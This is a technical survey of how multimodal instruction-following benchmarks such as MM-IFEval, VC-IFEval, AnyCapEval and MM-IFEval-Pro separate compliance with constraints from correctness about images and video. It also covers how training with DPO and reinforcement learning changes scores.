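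A MIA-Bench score combines correctness and compliance, because describing the image is worth 4 to 6 of the 10 points when an instruction asks for it. The separate grades distinguish the two. Qian and colleagues gave LLaVA-NeXT-13B extra supervised training on varied instructions, and its total rose from 69.16% to 78.85%. Most of the improvement was evidently in compliance, since its score for respecting length limits rose by 17 points, while its score for description hardly changed (86.75% to 86.90%) and its score for reading text in images fell by 3 points. The model also lost between 0.2 and 2.4 points on each of seven other visual benchmarks.

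Ding and colleagues criticized tests like MIA-Bench because nearly all recent models scored above 80% and because a judge model is unreliable at checking exact requirements such as a word count. *MMMT-IF* (2024) had already used programs to check constraints in conversations about images, where models struggled mainly to find instructions scattered through the conversation.

### How MM-IFEngine builds its training data

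MM-IFEngine starts by discarding images that are blurry or have little in them. If an image has no question attached, GPT-4o proposes tasks that suit the image, such as writing a caption or a short story. If an image already has a question, the researchers keep it unless it includes answer options or worked examples, because these would leave little room for constraints.

A language model then picks constraints from 32 types and writes a specific version of each. The types cover length, numbers, language and formatting, rhetoric and logic, role and tone, and keywords. For a picture of a kitchen and the question "What are the chefs doing?", the constraints might be to use 20 to 30 words and not mention the chefs' gender or utensils. Because constraints can contradict each other or the task (a one-word answer can't have three paragraphs), another language model removes any that conflict.

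Ding and colleagues generated the target responses with InternVL2.5-78B-MPO, one of the strongest open models at the time. The model often broke a constraint, so they kept only the responses that met at least 80% of their constraints. The dataset, MM-IFInstruct-23k, has 23,000 items with 3 to 12 constraints each.

They reused these responses as the preferred ones in a second dataset, MM-IFDPO-23k, for direct preference optimisation (DPO). To produce the rejected responses, the researchers gave a smaller model, Qwen2-VL-7B, the same prompt with a third, two thirds or all of the constraints removed, or with all the constraints but no image. With $y^+$ for the preferred response and $y^-$ for the rejected one, the DPO loss is

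$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x, I)}{p_0(y^+ \mid x, I)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x, I)}{p_0(y^- \mid x, I)}\right)$$

Here $p_0$ is the model before this training, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how closely the new model stays to the old one. The loss falls when the preferred response gains more probability, relative to the old model, than the rejected one. The instruction $x$ always includes the constraints, even if Qwen2-VL-7B generated the rejected response without them. The model therefore learns to avoid answers that would have been reasonable if the user had set no constraints.

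### MM-IFEval and its three scoring methods

The test, MM-IFEval, has 400 questions, which people checked for conflicts. In 300 "compose-level" questions, the constraints apply to the response, with an average of 5.1 constraints per question. The other 100 are "perception-level" questions, which have known answers that require looking closely at the image. In one, the model must list the letters on a poster that would remain visible if its right half were covered, in reading order and separated by commas.

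Ding and colleagues score the constraints on responses in three ways:

- **Program:** a language model reads the limits from the instruction, such as 50 to 80 words, and a fixed function checks the response against them.
- **Direct judgement:** a judge model receives the constraint and the response and decides whether the response complies.
- **Comparison:** the model under test answers again without the constraint, and the judge decides whether the original response fits the constraint better.

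The supplement to *MM-IFEngine* (2025) assigns seven of the 32 constraint types to programs alone, 16 to direct judgement and six to comparison. The other three, which are keyword types that name exact words, use both a program and direct judgement. The judge is therefore still involved in scoring 25 types, including some that a program could check, such as whether a response is well-formed XML. On a sample of 162 constraints, the scores agreed with human judgement 90.74% of the time.

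Comparison comes closest of the three methods to testing controllability, because it measures what changes in the output when the instruction changes. But it could penalise a model whose default output already fits the request. If a model always writes in a reassuring tone, asking for that tone will make little difference.

### One question and its eight constraints

One compose-level question shows a dog and asks what might have led to its behaviour. It has eight constraints. Here is an invented response that should meet them all:

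It's hard to see a dog you love act this way, and it's natural to feel sorry for both of you. Your dog is probably frightened, and aggressive behavior is how a frightened dog asks for space. Someone came too close, and your dog had nowhere to go. You did nothing wrong, and your dog wasn't being mean. With more room and a little patience, you can make aggressive behavior less likely.

| Constraint | Scoring method | Why the response should pass |
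|---|---|---|
| Write for a dog lover | Comparison | It speaks to the reader's love for the dog |
| Present tense in the first paragraph, past in the second | Direct judgement | "is probably frightened", then "came too close" |
| Reassuring, empathetic tone | Comparison | "You did nothing wrong" |
| Exactly three paragraphs | Program | The count is three |
| "Sorry" at least twice | Program and direct judgement | The count is two |
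| Bold for the first "aggressive behavior" in each paragraph | Direct judgement | All three are in bold |
| A final paragraph that sums up | Direct judgement | It restates the explanation |
| Second person | Direct judgement | It addresses "you" throughout |

Nothing in this response depends on the photograph. The constraint about bold type reveals that the dog is aggressive, and the rest is a guess. If the photograph showed a dog guarding its food, the explanation would be wrong, but none of the eight checks would detect the mistake. *Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs* (2026) gives a real example from MM-IFEval in which a model satisfied a constraint without receiving the image.

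### What training on constraints changed

Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B on each dataset separately. Each IFEval figure below is the average of the share of prompts with every constraint met and the share of individual constraints met.

| Test | Before | After supervised tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-IFEval, all questions | 42.0 | 52.3 | 52.2 |
| MM-IFEval, compose-level | 42.7 | 57.0 | 55.2 |
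| MM-IFEval, perception-level | 40.0 | 38.0 | 43.0 |
| MIA-Bench | 80.5 | 87.7 | 88.1 |
| IFEval (text only) | 47.4 | 52.6 | 59.7 |
| Average of eight visual question-answering benchmarks | 72.3 | 70.7 | 72.4 |

DPO raised the model's score by 10.2 points on MM-IFEval, 7.6 on MIA-Bench and 12.3 on IFEval. More than 90% of the MM-IFEval gain came from the compose-level questions. The perception-level score rose by only three points, or three questions. In a second model, LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B, DPO raised the compose-level score from 45.9% to 58.7% and left the perception-level score at 21%. The training clearly improved compliance, but these results give little sign that it improved vision.

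The IFEval result differs from that of Shiono and colleagues, whose models usually followed instructions less well on text-only tasks after visual tuning. This is probably because MM-IFEngine's training data is full of explicit constraints.

DPO and supervised tuning tied on MM-IFEval, and most of DPO's advantage was on IFEval, though Ding and colleagues say that DPO clearly beats supervised tuning. DPO also did less harm to other abilities. Supervised tuning lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's score on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, from 86.7 to 81.8, while DPO left it at 86.8. However, DPO lowered the model's score on MMStar, a set of multiple-choice questions that require the image, from 60.8 to 58.5. Both methods slightly raised LLaVA-NeXT's average over the eight benchmarks.

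### Which rejected responses worked best

The researchers also trained Qwen2-VL-7B with each kind of rejected response on its own.

| How they made the rejected responses | MM-IFEval | MIA-Bench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 42.0 | 80.5 | 47.4 |
| One third of constraints removed | 51.5 | 88.2 | 57.9 |
| Two thirds removed | 51.2 | 88.0 | 58.4 |
| All removed | 52.2 | 88.1 | 59.7 |
| Image removed, all constraints kept | 48.4 | 86.9 | 54.7 |

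Ding and colleagues conclude that removing more constraints works better because it widens the gap between the two responses. The average over the three tests supports this for both models, but the differences are small, and on MM-IFEval, LLaVA-NeXT did best with only a third of the constraints removed. The main results come from removing all the constraints, although the supplement describes the dataset as made by removing a third.

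The version without images produced 6.4 of the 10.2 points on MM-IFEval, even though Qwen2-VL-7B had seen every constraint when it wrote the rejected responses. Most of the gain therefore didn't require leaving out constraints. One reason may be that Qwen2-VL-7B broke many constraints anyway. Another is that the preferred responses came from a model about ten times its size, so training may also have taught it to write more like that model. To isolate the effect of the constraints, both responses would need to come from the same model.

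### Results on newer models

When MM-IFEval was released, GPT-4o led with 64.6%, followed by GPT-4o mini with 62.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 61.7%. The best open model without the new training was Qwen2-VL-72B, with 50.8%. Newer, much smaller models have since caught up. Zeng, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured 60.8% for Qwen3.5-4B and 63.0% for Qwen3.5-9B in *VISA*.

The MM-IFEngine data also helps newer models less. When Zeng and colleagues used it to train Qwen3.5-4B, DPO raised the overall score by only 0.9 points. Supervised tuning left the score unchanged, because a three-point gain on compose-level questions cancelled out a nine-point loss on perception-level ones. A model that already follows most constraints has less to learn from an older model's responses. Zeng and colleagues' own data, which targeted constraints that Qwen3.5-4B still failed, raised its score to 63.9% with supervised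 tuning and 64.9% with rewards for meeting constraints.

In *VCIFBench*, Xu, Wu and Chang (2026) report the highest score in these 2026 papers, 69.76%, for a version of Qwen3-VL-8B that they trained on video instructions. But scores from different papers are not comparable. Before that training, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 68.15% in *VCIFBench* but 58.68% in *MM-IFEval-Pro* (Xiao, Ni and colleagues, 2026). The gap is almost as large as the whole gain from MM-IFEngine and comes entirely from the compose-level questions, most of which depend on a judge model. None of these papers reports an MM-IFEval score for the leading proprietary models of late 2026, so we don't know how much room for improvement the test still leaves.

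### Do models learn only the constraints in the test?

MM-IFEngine generated both the training data and the questions in MM-IFEval, using the same 32 types of constraint. Training on those types could therefore raise a model's MM-IFEval score without making it better at following constraints in general.

Pyatkin and colleagues found evidence of this problem in text models. They built IFBench, a set of 300 prompts with 58 new verifiable constraints, such as writing two statements for every question. Many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, but GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. This gap alone doesn't prove that models overfit to IFEval, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult constraints.

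Their training experiments are more convincing. They used reinforcement learning with the programs' checks as rewards. For example, models trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20 did worse than models trained on the tested range. The constraint was the same in both cases, so its difficulty can't explain the result. Adding IFEval's own templates to the training data improved IFEval scores but had much less effect on IFBench scores.

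Preference training shows the same pattern. Trained with DPO, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 79.67% on IFEval. Trained with reinforcement learning on the same prompts and constraints, the same starting model scored 89.65%. On IFBench, where the constraints were new, the scores were 29.3% and 30.6%, so reinforcement learning's lead fell from ten points to about one.

As a remedy, Pyatkin and colleagues made training more varied by writing 29 more constraints, combining several in each prompt and widening the ranges of numbers. With reinforcement learning, this raised the model's score from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. The IFBench constraints were not in the training data, so the model had generalized, though it still failed on them more than half the time.

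The remedy lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a judge model to rate general answers, from 33.5 to 21.3. In an extreme case, a model asked to solve a maths problem and include certain keywords kept repeating the keywords and ignored the problem. The researchers tried adding a bonus for responses that a separate reward model rated highly and a penalty for those it rated poorly. The AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score fell back to 30, erasing most of the improvement on new constraints.

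MM-IFEngine's gains on MIA-Bench and IFEval are some evidence against pure overfitting, because other researchers wrote those tests. But both tests include familiar constraints, such as length limits and required words. A stronger test would leave whole categories of constraint out of training, as Pyatkin and colleagues did with text. Their IFEval scores fell the most when they left out length or keyword constraints, and barely changed when they left out constraints on capital letters or layout. Ding and colleagues' ablations don't include such a test, so we can't tell how well their models would handle a new kind of constraint on an image.

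### Whether the gains extend to video

Xu and colleagues adapted the method to video. VCIFBench has 306 test instructions about clips of under two minutes and covers 40 types of constraint. Programs and a judge model score both the share of individual constraints met and the share of instructions with every constraint met. Gemini-3-Pro, the best of the ten models tested, met 86.59% of constraints but fully satisfied only 52.94% of instructions. Most instructions have four to seven constraints, and a model with an independent 87% chance of meeting each of five would meet them all about half the time.

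For training, the researchers made 540 instructions with two rejected responses each. They produced one by removing the constraints, as in MM-IFEngine. For the other, a model edited the preferred response to break one constraint, changing as little else as possible. The second kind avoids much of the problem with MM-IFEngine's pairs because the preferred and rejected responses differ mainly in compliance.

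| Model | Instructions fully satisfied, before and after DPO | Constraints met, before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.12% → 33.01% | 74.94% → 78.63% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 29.41% → 36.93% | 74.03% → 77.85% |

Preference training on constraints therefore works for video too, at least when the training data is video. Xu and colleagues did not test whether training on images improves performance on video. Training on video led to small gains on the image benchmark MM-IFEval, of 1.6 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and 2.2 for MiniCPM-o-4.5. The overfitting objection also applies to the video gains, because the training and test instructions came from the same process.

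After training, the models met about 60% of content constraints, such as which visible details to include. That was two to three points more than before, but content constraints remained the hardest kind. The untrained models also had trouble when the instruction depended on what the video showed. In 26 pairs of questions, they chose between two options, and the second question gave the same options in the opposite order. Gemini-3-Pro chose correctly both times in 21 pairs, and Qwen3-VL-8B in only four.

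*Video-IFBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a larger test, found the same weakness. It tested more than 20 models on about 1,500 instructions. Gemini-3-Pro again came first, fully satisfying 54.5% of the instructions. GPT-5.4 fully satisfied 43.2% of instructions with several tasks, but only 16.9% when it first had to work out from the video which of several instructions applied. It received only 50 frames per video, which may have made this harder.

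Xu and colleagues also wrote 100 instructions with constraints that can't all be met. Across ten models, only 60 of 1,000 responses pointed out the conflict. In the well-formed responses that the researchers examined closely, the models usually met some constraints and broke the others without comment. Training data like MM-IFEngine's contains no examples of such requests, because the pipeline removes conflicting constraints.

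## VC-IFEval and AnyCapEval: is a compliant response true to the image?

Training on MM-IFEngine's data made models better at meeting constraints, but most of the checks in MM-IFEval would also pass a response that described the wrong picture. Two other benchmarks are designed to separate compliance from content. VC-IFEval (January 2026) compares a model's responses with and without the image, and AnyCapEval (2025) gives captions one score for content and another for style. Neither isolates correctness, because VC-IFEval averages its two scores into one and AnyCapEval's scores overlap.

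### Meeting constraints without the image

*Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs*, the paper that introduced VC-IFEval, illustrates the problem with an item from MM-IFEval. The model must imagine it took a photograph and explain why it chose that moment. The response must be a journal entry with a title, exactly three paragraphs, two main points with bulleted details, and a closing summary. When the researchers removed the photograph, the model still wrote about finding "a fleeting moment of stillness" in a busy city. They report that this response met every constraint. The printed version has no bulleted lists, so it probably missed that constraint. The others concern layout and tone and would suit almost any photograph.

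One example can't show how often this happens, but researchers can measure it by running a whole benchmark without its images. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which introduces a Polish benchmark for vision-language models, does this while keeping the prompts and scoring rules the same. If a model met 80% of constraints with the images and 65% without them, most of its score would not be evidence that it had used the images. The benchmark also has a reverse test, which keeps the image and removes the question, to find items that a model can answer from the options alone.

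The VC-IFEval paper doesn't report a score of this kind for MM-IFEval or for its own benchmark. Instead, it makes the comparison with and without the image part of each model's score.

### How VC-IFEval scores a response

VC-IFEval has 300 items, each with an image, a task and a set of constraints that refer to the image. Models generated the items, people corrected ambiguous ones, and GPT-4o checked for conflicting constraints. Five of the ten constraint types concern visible features: position, attributes such as colour, comparisons, counts and written text. For example, the model may have to describe only the objects in the upper-right quarter of the picture. The other five call for inference or imagination, such as explaining how the atmosphere would change at night. These depend less on the image, because a model could probably write something acceptable about a street at night without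 seeing the street.

GPT-4o acts as the judge model and makes two judgements:

- **Constraint-following accuracy (CFA):** the judge checks the response against the image and gives each constraint one point if the response fully meets it and zero otherwise.
- **Image influence score (IIS):** the model under test answers the same prompt again without the image. The judge compares the two responses and decides whether the image influenced the first one.

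The final score is the average of the two over all $N$ items:

$$S = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\text{CFA}_i + \text{IIS}_i\right)$$

The paper inconsistently describes the first score as both a yes-or-no result for each item and the proportion of constraints met. The difference matters because, as the VCIFBench results showed, a model can meet most constraints but fully satisfy a much smaller share of instructions.

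The second score, IIS, has a bigger problem because it measures whether a response depends on the image, not whether it is true of the image. The researchers describe it as a test of whether the image helps the model meet the constraints, but they ask the judge only whether the image influenced the answer. The judge sees the question and the two responses, but not the image. Suppose a photograph shows two blue chairs. With the image, the model reports three red chairs, and without it, the model replies that it can't see a picture. The judge should correctly decide that the image influenced the response, but the description is still wrong, and only the first judgement can catch that mistake.

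IIS also depends on how a model responds without the image. A model that replies that it can't see anything gets credit because that reply is very different from the one it gives with the image. A model that guesses well may get no credit, even if it used the image properly when it had one.

### What the average hides

Two models can get the same final score for different reasons, as in this invented example.

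| Model | Constraint score | Image influence score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 |

Model A meets most of its constraints, but half of its responses would have been much the same without the image. Model B's responses depend on the image more often, but it breaks two constraints in five. A developer would want to train A to use the image and B to follow instructions, but couldn't tell this from the final score. The paper never reports the two scores separately for any model.

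This makes the training results hard to interpret. The researchers built 10,000 items for supervised tuning and 10,000 preference pairs for DPO. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which scored 67.3% on VC-IFEval, wrote the target responses. They trained two smaller models on each set. The last row for each model in the table is the average of the four visual benchmarks they report (MMT-Bench, MMBench, MM-Vet and POPE).

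| Model | Test | Before | After supervised tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VC-IFEval | 57.3 | 63.0 | 66.1 |
| | MM-IFEval | 54.3 | 55.0 | 55.8 |
| | IFEval (text only) | 69.4 | 69.6 | 70.1 |
| | Visual benchmarks | 76.6 | 75.7 | 76.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B | VC-IFEval | 50.1 | 53.3 | 60.2 |
| | MM-IFEval | 50.2 | 50.9 | 52.1 |
| | IFEval (text only) | 51.8 | 53.3 | 54.0 |
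| | Visual benchmarks | 64.0 | 64.6 | 64.5 |

DPO raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's VC-IFEval score by 8.8 points. The gain could be 8.8 points in both parts of the score, or 17.6 in one and none in the other. Average scores on the visual benchmarks changed by less than a point, so the models probably didn't get much better at extracting information from images. They may have made better use of the information they already extracted, or just become more compliant.

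Two further results suggest that compliance was a large part of the gain. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MM-IFEngine's preference data, whose constraints mostly concern the text of the response, raised its VC-IFEval score to 61.2. That increase was 44% of the gain from the researchers' own data. They also compared ways of producing the rejected responses, and the final score was 68.8 when they removed all the constraints from the prompt but only 59.3 when they removed the image. If the model had mainly been learning to use the image, we would expect removing the image to work better. This isn't conclusive, though, because a response written without the image may be so obviously worse that the model learns little from rejecting it.

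The training and test items also came from the same pipeline, so the objection about overfitting to MM-IFEval applies here too. The best version of the 7-billion-parameter model overtook the 32-billion-parameter model that had written its preferred responses. But after DPO, gains on other researchers' benchmarks were two points or less, except for LLaVA-NeXT's 2.2-point gain on IFEval.

Constraints that depend on the image are still difficult for much stronger models. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026) tested 16 models on constraints in system messages, the standing instructions a developer gives before the user writes anything. Visual constraints were the hardest of five categories for almost every model. GPT-5.4 scored 40.0 on them and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 37.8. When the user's request conflicted with the system message, Qwen3-VL-32B's score on visual constraints fell from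 22.2 to 1.4. Its score on format constraints fell just as sharply, from 35.7 to 1.2, so the drop had more to do with which instruction the model obeyed than with its vision.

### Key-point density in AnyCapEval

*AnyCap Project* (2025) introduced AnyCapEval to test how well models control captions for images, videos and audio. Each instruction specifies either content, such as the position of a blender in a kitchen, or style, such as a poem or a short caption. The two types are scored separately, so a caption written to a style instruction doesn't get a content score.

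For a content instruction, annotators list the key points that a good caption should contain. GPT-4o then checks which of them the caption mentions and describes correctly. The score is the number of matched key points per 100 words, called key-point density:

$$\text{KPD} = \frac{\text{matched key points}}{\text{words in the caption}} \times 100$$

A caption that matches six key points in 120 words scores 5, and one that matches the same six in 60 words scores 10. The shorter caption is no more accurate, but it may be more compliant. If the user asked only where the blender is, an extra 60 words about the fruit and the lighting go beyond the request.

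Density can also reward leaving out things that the user did want. The judge's prompt includes an example with six key points about the positions, clothes and actions of a man, a woman and a boy. The example caption has 19 words and mentions only where each person is, so it matches three of the six points, for a density of 15.8. A caption that matched all six would score lower if it had more than 38 words.

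The paper's appendix describes a penalty for captions that are too short or too long, which is meant to stop models from exploiting this. The penalty isn't in the published formula, and the paper doesn't give the acceptable range of lengths, so it is hard to know how well the penalty works.

A false statement lowers the score only slightly unless it contradicts a key point, in which case the judge gives no credit for that point. If a 60-word caption matches six key points and the model adds ten words about a dog that isn't there, the density falls from 10 to 8.6. Ten true but irrelevant words would lower it by the same amount.

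### A style score that depends on content

For style instructions, GPT-4o compares the caption with a reference and scores it from 0 to 4. A caption with no hallucinations gets 3 if it is about as good as the reference and 4 if it is better. A caption with some hallucination gets 2, one with a lot gets 1, and one whose content is entirely invented gets 0.

A skilfully written poem about the wrong animal could therefore get a lower style score than a dull poem about the right one. That is sensible if the aim is to reward useful captions, but a higher style score can then come from fewer mistakes as well as from better style. The researchers call content and style orthogonal, meaning that each can vary without the other, but under their own rubric the style score depends on the content.

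Length affects the score here too. When the instruction asks for a brief or detailed caption, the rubric caps the score at 1 point if the word count differs from the reference by more than 30%. If the reference has 50 words, a 66-word caption can't score above 1, however accurate and well written it is. This rule at least works against any preference judge models may have for long answers. But the judge model seems to apply it from the prompt, and a program would count words more reliably.

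### What the correction model improved

The AnyCap paper also introduces a model trained to correct other models' captions. It takes the image, the instruction and the first caption, and writes a new caption. Its training set has about 300,000 items, each with an instruction, a good caption and a caption that is usually worse. In roughly 40% of training examples, the first caption was already good, so that the model would learn when to leave a caption alone. Performance improved as this share rose to about 40% and declined noticeably above 50%.

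The table shows the average scores for image captions.

| System | Content (key points per 100 words) | Style (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.89 | 2.26 |
| GPT-4o with the 2B correction model | 4.11 | 2.46 |
| GPT-4o with the 8B correction model | 4.54 | 2.65 |

GPT-4o's weights stayed frozen, so the gains are evidence that a second, specially trained model can improve GPT-4o's captions, not that training made GPT-4o itself more controllable. The distinction may not matter much to a user who cares only about the final caption.

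The content score rose by 57% with the 8B model, but the captions didn't necessarily contain 57% more correct information. The score measures the density of matched key points, so it would have risen by the same amount if the correction model had kept every matched key point and shortened the captions by 36%. The paper doesn't report the changes in key points and word count separately.

Results on VidCapBench, a video captioning benchmark from other researchers, suggest that shortening explains much of the gain for GPT-4o. With the 8B correction model, GPT-4o's conciseness score rose from 6.3 to 9.3, but its accuracy only rose from 15.6 to 15.8 and its coverage from 87.8 to 88.0. Weaker models also became more accurate. For example, InternVL2.5-8B's accuracy rose from 12.8 to 14.8 and its precision from 51.6 to 57.1. The correction model probably fixed more mistakes in weaker models' captions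 because there were more to fix, while for GPT-4o it mostly removed words the instruction hadn't asked for.

Results on MIA-Bench are similar. The correction model raised GPT-4o's total score from 89.1 to 90.3. The score rose by four points for writing from a given perspective and by 0.1 for description.

### Format and content in IF-VidCap

*IF-VidCap* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead separates format, such as length, lists or valid JSON, from content, and scores both on the same caption. Its 1,400 instructions for captioning 350 short videos contain an average of six constraints each.

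For format, a language model finds the relevant part of the caption and a program checks it. For content, the judge answers questions using only the caption, and the researchers compare its answers with fixed answers that people checked in advance. One question might ask who the main character is and offer four options. The judge doesn't have to interpret the video, which removes one source of error. Unlike AnyCapEval's style judge, it also doesn't have to decide how good a caption is overall.

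The content score is closer to a measure of correctness than key-point density is, because extra words don't automatically lower it. But it also partly measures compliance. Some questions check only whether the caption attempts what the instruction requested, such as a summary, and others check that it leaves out what the user wanted excluded. A model that accurately described everything in the video could fail these. Like key-point density, the score can also miss a false detail that none of the questions cover.

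Every general-purpose model in the main results met more of the format constraints than the content constraints. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best overall, met 87.8% of format constraints and 59.0% of content constraints, but only 27.8% of its captions met every constraint. Tarsier2, a model that specialises in detailed video captions, met only 27.8% of format constraints and 24.0% of content constraints. Li and colleagues say that such models tend to describe a video indiscriminately, so training a model to describe more doesn't by itself make it controllable.

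They also tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 46,000 examples. The share of format constraints it met rose from 73.8% to 78.8%, while the share of content constraints rose from 39.7% to 41.6%. Format improved by more than twice as many percentage points, which a single average would have hidden. The training data may explain part of the difference. Li and colleagues had a text-only model write instructions to match existing captions, so that model could work only with what the captions mentioned.

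### Two scores for the same response

*MMIFEvol* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating correctness from compliance. A judge model scores every response twice, each time at 0, 25, 75 or 100. It has to consider only whether the response answers the question correctly when scoring accuracy, and only whether it meets the constraints when scoring following. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B counted three giraffes in a picture of seven, it got 0 for accuracy and 100 for following.

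Following instructions and being accurate about the image don't always go together. On the easiest kind of task, which asks whether an object is present, the correlation between Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores for the two was only 0.41. The model was often right about the image but had trouble keeping to word limits.

Wang and colleagues then tuned three models on 52,000 responses from a larger model. The table shows the models' results on single-task instructions after training on instructions that combined several tasks.

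| Model | Accuracy, before and after | Following, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 58.5 → 76.2 | 63.6 → 88.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | 71.9 → 80.7 | 80.4 → 95.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 67.2 → 79.7 | 67.1 → 95.8 |

Both scores rose for all three models, and the instruction-following score rose more. The Qwen2.5-VL-7B figures need some caution, because the paper's main results give its instruction-following score before tuning as 82.8, not 67.1. With that starting point, the gain would be 13 points, about the same as the model's gain in accuracy, instead of 28.7. Wang and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

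These results are better evidence than any single average that tuning can improve both abilities. How much better depends on whether form affects the judge's accuracy ratings. If the judge tends to rate tidy answers as more accurate, some of the measured gain in accuracy is actually a gain in compliance.

### How far the judges agree with people

All these benchmarks rely on language models as judges, and the evidence for their reliability varies a great deal.

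| Benchmark | What people checked | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| VC-IFEval | Constraints that the judge marked as broken | 90% |
| VC-IFEval | Whether the image influenced the response | 92% |
| IF-VidCap | Format constraints (GPT-5-mini as judge) | 96.9% |
| IF-VidCap | Content constraints (GPT-5-mini as judge) | 96.1% |

The first figure for VC-IFEval measures only how often the judge is right when it marks a constraint as broken. People checked a sample of these constraints and agreed that 90% were broken. They didn't look for broken constraints that the judge had passed, which are the more worrying errors in a test meant to catch responses that are compliant but untrue. If the judge marked 200 constraints as broken and was right about 180, its agreement rate would be 90% whether it had missed 10 other broken constraints or 300. The sample also came from the preference-training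 data, not from the benchmark's 300 items.

Some disagreement is unavoidable, because people don't always agree with each other about these constraints. In the paper's example, two annotators assessed a description of a ski resort against five constraints and disagreed about whether it had considered the overall mood and atmosphere.

For AnyCapEval, the researchers report no agreement rate for the style judge. On about 200 captions, they found that key-point density matched people's ratings of relevance much better than a simple count of the information in the caption did. They also had about a dozen people compare GPT-4o's captions with the corrected ones, which were preferred in most categories. These people had been told that a caption shouldn't contain irrelevant material, so they had been asked to value the same brevity that the density score rewards.

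IF-VidCap has the strongest evidence, since Li and colleagues compared the judge with people across the whole test set. The agreement figure for format is still less impressive than it looks, because the best models meet more than 80% of format constraints, and a judge that passed everything would agree with people more than 80% of the time on those models. The figure for content is more convincing because models fail those constraints much more often. The annotators started from drafts that came with an automatic evaluator's verdicts, which may have influenced them, although they changed 83.6% of the drafts.

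A judge's small errors also add up when an instruction has several constraints. If a judge is right about each constraint 96% of the time and its errors are independent, it will be right about all six constraints in a typical IF-VidCap instruction only 78% of the time. The share of constraints met is therefore more reliable than the share of instructions fully satisfied.

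## MM-IFEval-Pro: do gains in format raise accuracy scores?

If a benchmark marks correct answers wrong because of their format, training a model to follow format instructions should raise its accuracy score even if its vision stays the same. Xiao and colleagues make this argument in their September 2026 paper on MM-IFEval-Pro, which provides training data and a test in English and Chinese. They trained two models on the data and tested them on nine general visual benchmarks. The average score rose slightly for one model and fell slightly for the other. Their method also risks teaching a model to neglect the rest of a request, because it rewards the model for meeting constraints.

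### Rewards for meeting constraints

The training set has 13,547 items, each with an image, a request and, on average, three constraints. The constraints include word limits for each paragraph, a set number of decimal places and valid JSON. Programs check every constraint, so neither training nor testing needs a judge model. The researchers removed contradictory requests from the main part of the data by having a vision-language model answer each one and keeping only the requests whose responses met every constraint. This also removed requests that were too hard for that model. Most of the 1,279 test items came from the same process, so they may be fairly easy.

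Xiao and colleagues used reinforcement learning. For a response $y$ to a request with $n$ constraints, the reward is the share of constraints met:

$$r(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i(y)$$

where $v_i(y)$ is 1 if the response passes the program for constraint $i$ and 0 if it fails. The model writes four responses to each request, and training makes those that beat the group's average more likely.

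In one example, the user asks for a humorous caption in Chinese for a picture of a crowded supermarket, with exactly four sentences of 5 to 20 characters each. If one sentence is too long, the response meets only one of the two constraints and earns 0.5. The programs don't check whether the caption is funny or has anything to do with supermarkets, so neither affects the reward. Both models still wrote about the supermarket after training.

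### Checking format and content together

Some items test content as well as format. The researchers took images with known bounding boxes and asked for the box in a particular layout, such as four numbers in square brackets or a JSON object with named fields. One program checks the layout, and another measures how much the model's box overlaps the correct one.

They did the same for questions about charts with numerical answers. Suppose a chart shows sales of 42 million, and the user wants the number after "Answer:" with one decimal place. If these are the only two checks, the possible rewards are as follows.

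| Response | Format check | Content check | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer: 42.0" | pass | pass | 1 |
| "Answer: 37.0" | pass | fail | 0.5 |
| "Sales were 42.0 million." | fail | fail | 0 |
| "Sales were 37.0 million." | fail | fail | 0 |

Both programs look for the number in the same place, so a correct number anywhere else fails both checks. A wrong answer in the right format therefore gets a higher reward than a right answer in the wrong format. This matters mainly early in training, because once all four responses to a question have the right format, only the content check can give them different rewards. If only one is correct, the rewards are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and training reinforces the correct one.

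Developers can make the reward depend more heavily on correctness. *StructReward* (2026), a method for multimodal reasoning, gives 0.10 for the right format and 0.25 for the right final answer. The largest part of the reward is for the reasoning steps, and it counts only if the final answer is right. A well-formatted wrong answer receives at most about 8% of the maximum reward.

### A large gain on one test and small gains on others

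The table shows both models before and after training. On MM-IFEval, the 100 perception-level questions are the ones that test vision most directly.

| Test | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MM-IFEval-Pro | 78.73 → 89.31 | 64.64 → 87.55 |
| MM-IFEval, all questions | 58.68 → 61.73 | 47.13 → 50.13 |
| MM-IFEval, compose-level | 61.28 → 65.02 | 51.57 → 55.92 |
| MM-IFEval, perception-level | 51 → 52 | 34 → 33 |
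| MIA-Bench | 84.86 → 86.46 | 82.11 → 84.55 |
| IFEval (text only) | 83.92 → 86.69 | 72.64 → 78.93 |

On MM-IFEval-Pro, Qwen3-VL's failures fell by half and InternVL3.5's by almost two thirds. Both models gained only about three points on MM-IFEval, all from compose-level questions. Perception-level scores moved by one question in each direction, which is no evidence that the models became better at reading images.

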